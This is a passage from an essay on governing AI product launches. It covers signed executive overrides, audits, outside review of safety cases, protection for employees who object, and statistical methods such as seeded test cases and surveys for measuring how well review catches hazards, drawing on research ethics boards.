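> I am releasing the agent to run unattended, against the reviewers' advice. They put the chance of serious data loss this year at 3%. I think it is below 0.5%, because we now require customers to back up every hour. If we see two unrequested deletions in the first month, I will withdraw the agent. The board has this note and the reviewers' full report.

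The note shows exactly where the executive disagrees with the reviewers. If the backups turn out not to work, everyone knows that the reason for the override no longer holds. The note also names the one person who made the decision, whereas Gennai and her critics still disagree about who decided to launch Bard.

The evidence for signed overrides is indirect. OpenAI could explain its sycophancy mistake partly because people remembered what the testers had said and why the company had gone ahead. But nobody seems to have tested whether signing a note makes executives more careful. Some executives would avoid leaving a record that a court might read, perhaps by asking the reviewers to withdraw their objection. A company should therefore ask its reviewers privately how often someone pressed them to change a finding. If executives sign overrides every week, either the reviewers' standard is too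 strict or the executives aren't taking it seriously.

Internal auditors can check whether any of this happens by comparing launch dates with the dates tests finished, seeing whether teams met the conditions of their approvals, and looking for launches that never went to review. Annual audits at Veterans Affairs hospitals show that such checks are feasible, since they found missing consent forms that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. There is less evidence that audits improve decisions. Federal inspections of American universities' paperwork led to better paperwork, and Coast approved a fake study even though it advertised a "triple check" of its own work.

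Auditors should therefore redo some of the reviewers' work as well as read the file. In Coast's case, searching the public database for the device would have been enough. Auditors can also submit invented projects, as the GAO did. They should report to the board of directors, because otherwise an executive who had signed the overrides would oversee the people counting them.

### Outside review of safety cases

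A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders who read one are less likely than employees to fear for their jobs or share the team's assumptions. Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Washington Post after the GPT-4o launch that the public had no meaningful assurance that companies follow their internal policies. Outside reviewers with access to the tests and the dates could have settled much of the argument over the launch.

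The GAO's test contains evidence for and against paying outsiders to do this. Two of the three commercial boards turned down a customer, so a fee doesn't always buy approval. Coast's approval shows that a fee sometimes might, or that a board that depends on speed will sometimes not look. To reduce the risk, the company's board of directors should choose the outside reviewers, pay them the same whatever they conclude, and give them long contracts that the product teams can't cancel. The reviewers also need enough time. If they receive a 300-page safety case two days before a launch, they will be in the position the Safety Advisory Group was in with GPT-4o.

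Outside reviewers should also be able to ask for new tests. The two careful boards stopped the study because they doubted that it was safe, though neither realised that the device was fake. They asked for evidence that an honest company would have had, and the investigators couldn't supply it. An outside reviewer of an AI system could ask for the records of a test that the safety case only summarises, or choose 50 new prompts and watch the team run them.

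Outside review can't replace internal reviewers, who see a project months earlier and know which awkward questions to ask. It is also still advisory at the biggest AI companies, so an executive can ignore outside reviewers as easily as internal ones unless the outside reviewers can publish their conclusions or take them to a regulator.

### Protecting people who object

Many of the people who described these events would speak only anonymously. The Washington Post's sources on GPT-4o feared retaliation, and so did most of the academics who criticised their own ethics boards to the Institute for Progress. A former Google employee told Bloomberg that managers had discouraged work on fairness to the point that it affected a performance review. Several others said that new rules for the company's mailing lists, supposedly meant to reduce toxicity, were a way of policing what they said. In June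 2024, current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements that stopped them from warning regulators and the public.

This is good evidence that people are afraid, but much weaker evidence of how often companies punish them. Journalists tend to hear from people who have had bad experiences, and a company can have other reasons to dismiss someone who has raised concerns. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that Kim now heads a think tank focused on AI safety. That shows he cares about the subject, but it doesn't show why xAI dismissed him.

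Protecting objectors won't stop a launch by itself, so their objections also need to reach someone who has to answer them. Thousands of Google employees saw the message asking the company not to launch Bard, and many agreed with it, but the launch went ahead. A company could let any employee send an objection to the head of review and a named board member, and promise a written reply before the launch. The Institute for Progress proposes something similar for research, with an anonymous channel to the federal regulator and rules against retaliation.

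A promise not to retaliate is hard to verify, because a bad performance review can always have another explanation. A year after people object, the company could compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues. With only five objectors a year, the comparison would prove very little, but if four of them had left, the directors should talk to all five.

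## Measuring whether review catches hazards and spares safe work

Independent reviewers can still be bad at the job, so a company needs to measure how many hazards they catch and how much safe work they stop. It can copy few methods from ethics boards. After fifty years of compulsory review in the US, nobody knows how much harm the boards prevent.

### What the research on ethics boards left out

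In 2011, Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards. Some of these dealt with "outcomes", but as *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* describes them, these were mostly differences in what boards decided about matters such as consent and compensation, not in what then happened to participants.

Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) searched more widely in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* and found 198 articles. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none gave a measurable definition. Only seven studied research participants, and none reported a controlled trial of any review procedure. One unusual study followed up projects that a British committee had approved between 1970 and 1978. Researchers had completed 43% of them and abandoned 20%.

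Costs are much easier to count. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* followed a study of addiction treatment that one university's board had already approved. Boards at eight medical centres reviewed it again, at a cost of $56,191, or 16.8% of the research budget for the period. The sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages, and the study's essential procedures never changed. The researchers concluded that the extra review had no discernible effect on the protection of participants. They were probably right about this study, but they also cited the fact that no one was harmed, which is weak evidence because an observational study would rarely harm anyone even without review.

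GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two federal agencies that oversee the boards had never assessed whether they protect people. The agencies inspect boards for compliance, and the most common faults in the Food and Drug Administration's warning letters were poor meeting minutes and missing written procedures. Nine of the 11 organisations that GAO questioned collected data on their own performance. They mostly tracked the number of reviews, turnaround time, customer satisfaction and compliance, and only one surveyed research participants.

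GAO recommended that the health department bring experts together to find better measures and adopt them where appropriate. The department held several meetings but adopted no new measures, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

The Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), which began in 2018, has made the most sustained attempt to do better, but its members have mainly documented how little boards measure. In *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight*, Abdirisak describes the members' analysis of ten tools for assessing boards, eight of which had no way to assess what happened to participants. Relias Media's *Participant Protection Is IRBs’ Mission, but Difficult to Measure* reports that when members asked board directors what makes a board good, the directors mentioned compliance, staff qualifications and helping research along,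 but not protecting participants.

*Defining and Advancing IRB Quality & Effectiveness* (Fernandez Lynch, 2024), by one of AEREO's leaders, proposes judging boards by whether their decisions are reasonable. Anyone can check whether a driver broke a rule such as a speed limit, but two careful people can apply a standard such as "reasonable care" differently. Since boards mostly apply standards, Fernandez Lynch argues, it often makes little sense to ask whether they got a case right. She would instead look for signs of a sound process: expertise, careful deliberation, attention to precedent and contact with the people a decision affects.

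The department's advisory committee, SACHRP (2023), thought this fit the purpose of ethics review but would be very difficult to measure. An AI company also can't rely on it alone, because a well-informed panel might reasonably approve a model and still be wrong about what it can do. The company would want to know how often that happens.

### Why approval rates and speed mislead

Two companies can have the same 99% approval rate even if one is rubber-stamping and the other has an excellent review process. Suppose each approves 990 of 1,000 submissions. At the first, 20 submissions are dangerous and the reviewers block ten of the 1,000 at random, so nearly all the dangerous ones go through. At the second, teams know the rules and fix 15 of 20 hazards before they submit. The reviewers then block the five projects that are still dangerous, along with five safe ones.

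A count of refusals has the same problem. If refusals fall by half, teams may have learned what reviewers want, reviewers may have stopped looking, or engineers may have learned to hide things. It helps to compare early drafts with the approved versions and count the changes that removed a specific hazard, excluding changes to the wording of a form.

AEREO's *Effectiveness vs Efficiency* points out that turnaround time measures only efficiency. Cutting it may not get projects approved sooner. At a 2024 federal webinar, a research official from Penn State said that the university's review staff had cut the time they took, but then found that researchers were taking longer on their part of the process (OHRP and FDA, *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness*, 2024).

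### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even very good reviewers will block more safe projects than dangerous ones if danger is rare. Suppose teams submit 1,000 projects, of which 20 are dangerous. Reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly block 5% of the safe ones:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Approved | 2 | 931 | 933 |

The reviewers let 95% of safe projects through, but about 73% of their blocks (49 of 67) hit safe work because safe projects outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to one. An engineer who hears the 73% figure may conclude that the reviewers are hopeless. If a missed hazard is a loss of 100 and a false block is a loss of 1, as in earlier examples, the 18 correct blocks prevent a loss of 1,800 and the 49 false ones cause a loss of 49.

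The share of blocks that are wrong also depends on which projects reach the reviewers. If triage sends them only the 200 riskiest, including all 20 dangerous ones, the same reviewers, judging no better than before, will correctly block 18 projects and wrongly block nine. The share of blocks that are wrong then falls from 73% to 33%.

Having a second reviewer recheck every block reduces false blocks further, but it can do more harm than good, as can an appeal that decides each case afresh. Suppose a second reviewer, as accurate as the first and working independently, rereads the original 67 blocked projects and releases any that seem safe. That reviewer will uphold about 16 of the 18 correct blocks and only two or three of the 49 false ones, so just 13% of the remaining blocks will be wrong. But the reviewer will also release nearly two more dangerous projects, raising the number of missed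 hazards from two to almost four. The company gains about 47 from the safe projects released and loses about 180 from the dangerous ones.

Appeals work better here too under the narrower test, which lets the second reviewer overturn a block only after finding a specific mistake. If this releases half of the blocked safe projects and one in 100 of the blocked dangerous ones, the company gains about 25 and loses 18. About 58% of the remaining blocks are still wrong, so a manager who looked only at that percentage would choose the worse arrangement. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a safe project that alarmed the first reviewer will often alarm the second.

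In practice, a company sees only the right-hand column of the table. It knows that reviewers blocked 67 projects and approved 933, but not how many of each were dangerous. The remaining methods estimate the missing numbers.

### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is a submission with a known right answer, put through review to see whether the reviewers reach it. GAO lists invented research protocols among the ways to assess ethics boards, though few people have studied or used this method. In GAO's own undercover test in 2009, one of three boards approved a fake medical device, which showed that the method can expose a serious failure.

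An AI company could make its test cases in pairs, one hazardous and one safe, so that a team can't get a perfect score by blocking everything. For example, both cases could have the same summary, which describes a coding agent working in a sealed environment. In the hazardous case, an attached configuration file gives the agent a password to live customer systems, and in the safe case the password is missing. Reviewers who read the files will block the first and approve the second, while reviewers who react to the words "coding agent" will treat both the same way.

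The scorer should record whether reviewers found the planted hazard as well as whether they blocked the project, because a reviewer could reject the coding agent over a missing signature without noticing the hazard.

A small number of test cases gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch hazards. If they catch 18 of 20 planted hazards, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is roughly 70% to 97%. At the lower end they would miss six of the 20 dangerous projects in the earlier example, and at the upper end they would usually miss one or none. With 90 caught out of 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%, but few companies could invent 100 convincing cases a year. Five pairs a quarter is more realistic. At that size, a drop from five hazards caught to four in one quarter means very little, so the company should add up the results over a year.

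The interval accounts only for chance, though. Whoever writes the cases can plant only hazards they can imagine, and the most worrying capability of a new model may be one nobody has thought of. Reviewers may also do well because they realise that a project is invented, perhaps from the fact that no colleague has ever mentioned it. Changing one fact in a real submission makes a test harder to spot. Cases based on last year's incidents are useful for checking that reviewers have learned from those incidents, but they make the catch rate look too high if reviewers simply remember what happened.

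Test cases also lengthen the queue, as second readings do. In the earlier model, forty test cases a year would raise a busy reviewer's average time from one week to more than four, so the company should add capacity first. It should tell reviewers and engineers that it runs such tests, without revealing which cases are tests. One person outside the review team needs to keep the list, partly to make sure nobody launches a planted project after the reviewers approve it.

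### Rereading real decisions

Independent second readings of real submissions test consistency, and they can also help to show whether past decisions were sound, because real submissions contain messy details that invented ones lack. *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* describes a precedent in which federal inspectors visiting ethics boards read 20 to 35 randomly selected protocols. Cohen's kappa can measure how closely the two readers agree, but not whether either was right.

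Approvals and refusals need different samples. If two of 933 approved projects are dangerous, a random sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including either. Rereading approvals is therefore a poor way to find missed hazards, unless the company samples high-risk work more heavily. It works better for finding careless reasoning, such as an approval that relied on a test nobody ran. The 67 refusals are few enough to reread 30 or even all of them, and if nobody can describe how a refused project could cause harm, that is a strong sign of over-caution.

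For both samples, the rereader can ask whether the board's conclusion was justified given the information it had. Luke Gelinas, who chairs ethics boards at a commercial firm, suggested this question at the webinar. It avoids blaming reviewers for bad luck, but it could wrongly excuse them if they never asked for information they needed, so the rereader should also check whether they asked for it.

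A company can't observe what a blocked project would have done, but it can get partial evidence by tracking what happens in the year after each refusal. Some teams will fix the problem and launch, and some competitors will release nearly the same product. If a competitor's product causes no trouble among similar users for a year, the refusal may have been too strict, though a harm with a 1% chance of happening in that year would usually not have appeared either way.

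### Tracing incidents back to decisions

When an AI product causes harm or nearly does, the company should find out why review didn't prevent it. The team may never have submitted the project, or triage may have sent it to light review. Reviewers may have missed the hazard, or they may have spotted it but been overruled by an executive or had one of their conditions ignored by the team. Each case needs a different remedy, and more training for reviewers would help only if they missed the hazard.

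Counting incidents is a poor way to score reviewers. Gelinas warned that judging ethics boards by harms to participants would produce many false alarms, because people can be hurt in a study that a board reviewed well. They can also come through a badly reviewed study unhurt. Rosenfeld adds that no system records how often research harms people, and that even if one did, it would be hard to attribute those harms to a board. During the last revision of the Common Rule, federal agencies considered a central database of such events but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that it would be a valid measure.

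A year without incidents is weak evidence that review catches hazards. Suppose each dangerous project that gets through has a one-in-five chance of causing a noticeable incident within the year. If reviewers miss two of 20, there is a 64% chance of no incidents. If they miss ten, the chance is still 11%. With no review it would be about 1%, so a year without incidents would be good evidence that review helps if the company knew there were 20 dangerous projects. But it doesn't know that, and if there were only two, the chance of no incidents would be 64% even without review.

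For low-risk work, a company could run a controlled trial to measure what review adds. It could randomly assign minor changes to light review or to a log entry alone, then count the problems in each group. To have a good chance of distinguishing a 2% problem rate from a 4% one, it would need about 1,100 changes in each group, which a large company could collect in a year. Companies shouldn't try this with dangerous work, where a single missed hazard in the unreviewed group could be a disaster.

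### Asking the people under review

Submitters know things that aren't in their files, such as whether they left something out. Many universities survey them. The University of Oregon's *2025 IRB/RCS Survey Results* (2026) reports on a repeat of a 2023 survey, so readers can look for changes between the two. But only 66 people took part, 26 of them from the College of Education, so a small change might only reflect who replied.

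An AI company could use paired ratings like those in the IRB Researcher Assessment Tool to find out what bothers its engineers most. It should also ask them directly whether they have dropped or delayed a useful project in the past year to avoid review, and whether they have described a project so that it would get less scrutiny. The survey also has to go to people who submitted nothing, since they include anyone who has given up on the process.

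Engineers may not believe that a survey on a company computer is anonymous. An old technique protects them better. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. If 60% answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other ten come from the half who told the truth, so roughly 20% of engineers have disguised a project. Because the coin adds noise, the margin of error with 400 replies is about ten points either way. Small companies would therefore do better to have an outsider run an ordinary survey.

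High satisfaction doesn't prove that review is good, because engineers might be just as happy with reviewers who approve everything. Fernandez Lynch reports that ethics offices often treat good relations with researchers as a sign of effectiveness.

### A quarterly set of measures

Any measure that managers reward will change what reviewers do. SACHRP compares this with schools that teach to the test and neglect everything else. Pairing each figure for speed or burden with one for quality makes it harder to improve the first by sacrificing the second. Four pairs are probably enough:

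| Speed or burden | Quality | How people could game the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first contact to decision: the median, and the time within which 95% of cases finish | Planted hazards found | Give advice off the record before the clock starts; warn reviewers about test cases |
| Share of work that gets light review or none | Share of a random sample that triage sorted correctly | Choose easy entries for the sample; let the team that sorted them check them |
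| Project-weeks lost to blocks and conditions | Safe twins approved, and refusals that a second reader upholds | Record a refusal as "awaiting information"; plant safe cases that look harmless |
| Hours that teams spend on each submission | Launches that skipped review, and engineers who admit disguising a project | Survey only teams that won approval; let managers see who said what |

The company should report incidents separately, with an account of each, because there will be too few for a meaningful percentage. It should also keep the individual times summarized in the first row. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, argues that an average hides whether a board is slow with everything or only with complex studies.

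Most ways of gaming these measures become harder if internal auditors choose the samples, plant the cases and report to the board of directors. Managers shouldn't tie anyone's bonus to these numbers. With 20 planted hazards a year, a reviewer could lose the bonus through bad luck, and everyone would have a reason to find out which cases were fake.

The figures are most useful when read together. These invented results, each from a full year, show three ways in which review can go wrong:

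| | Over-caution | Rubber-stamping | Lost trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hazards found | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Safe twins approved | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 95% of light reviews finish within | 4 weeks | 1 day | 4 days |
| Launches that skipped review | 4 | 3 | 25 |
| Engineers who admit disguising a project | 15% | 3% | 40% |

In the first column, the reviewers find nearly every hazard but can't recognise safe work, so they need clearer thresholds and perhaps more limited releases. A manager who saw only the catch rate would think they were doing well. In the second column, everyone is content, but the reviewers miss more than half of the hazards. They may need more time for each case, more expertise, or an executive who will back them when they object.

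The problem in the third column is the easiest to miss, because the reviewers are quick and accurate with the cases they see. Test cases can't reveal it, since the people who write them include all the evidence a reviewer needs, while an engineer who distrusts the process may leave some out. It shows up only in the survey and in the company's computing and launch logs. Retraining the reviewers wouldn't help. The company should first find out what the teams that bypassed review were trying to avoid, which might be a form that takes two days to fill in or an unexplained refusal from three years ago.
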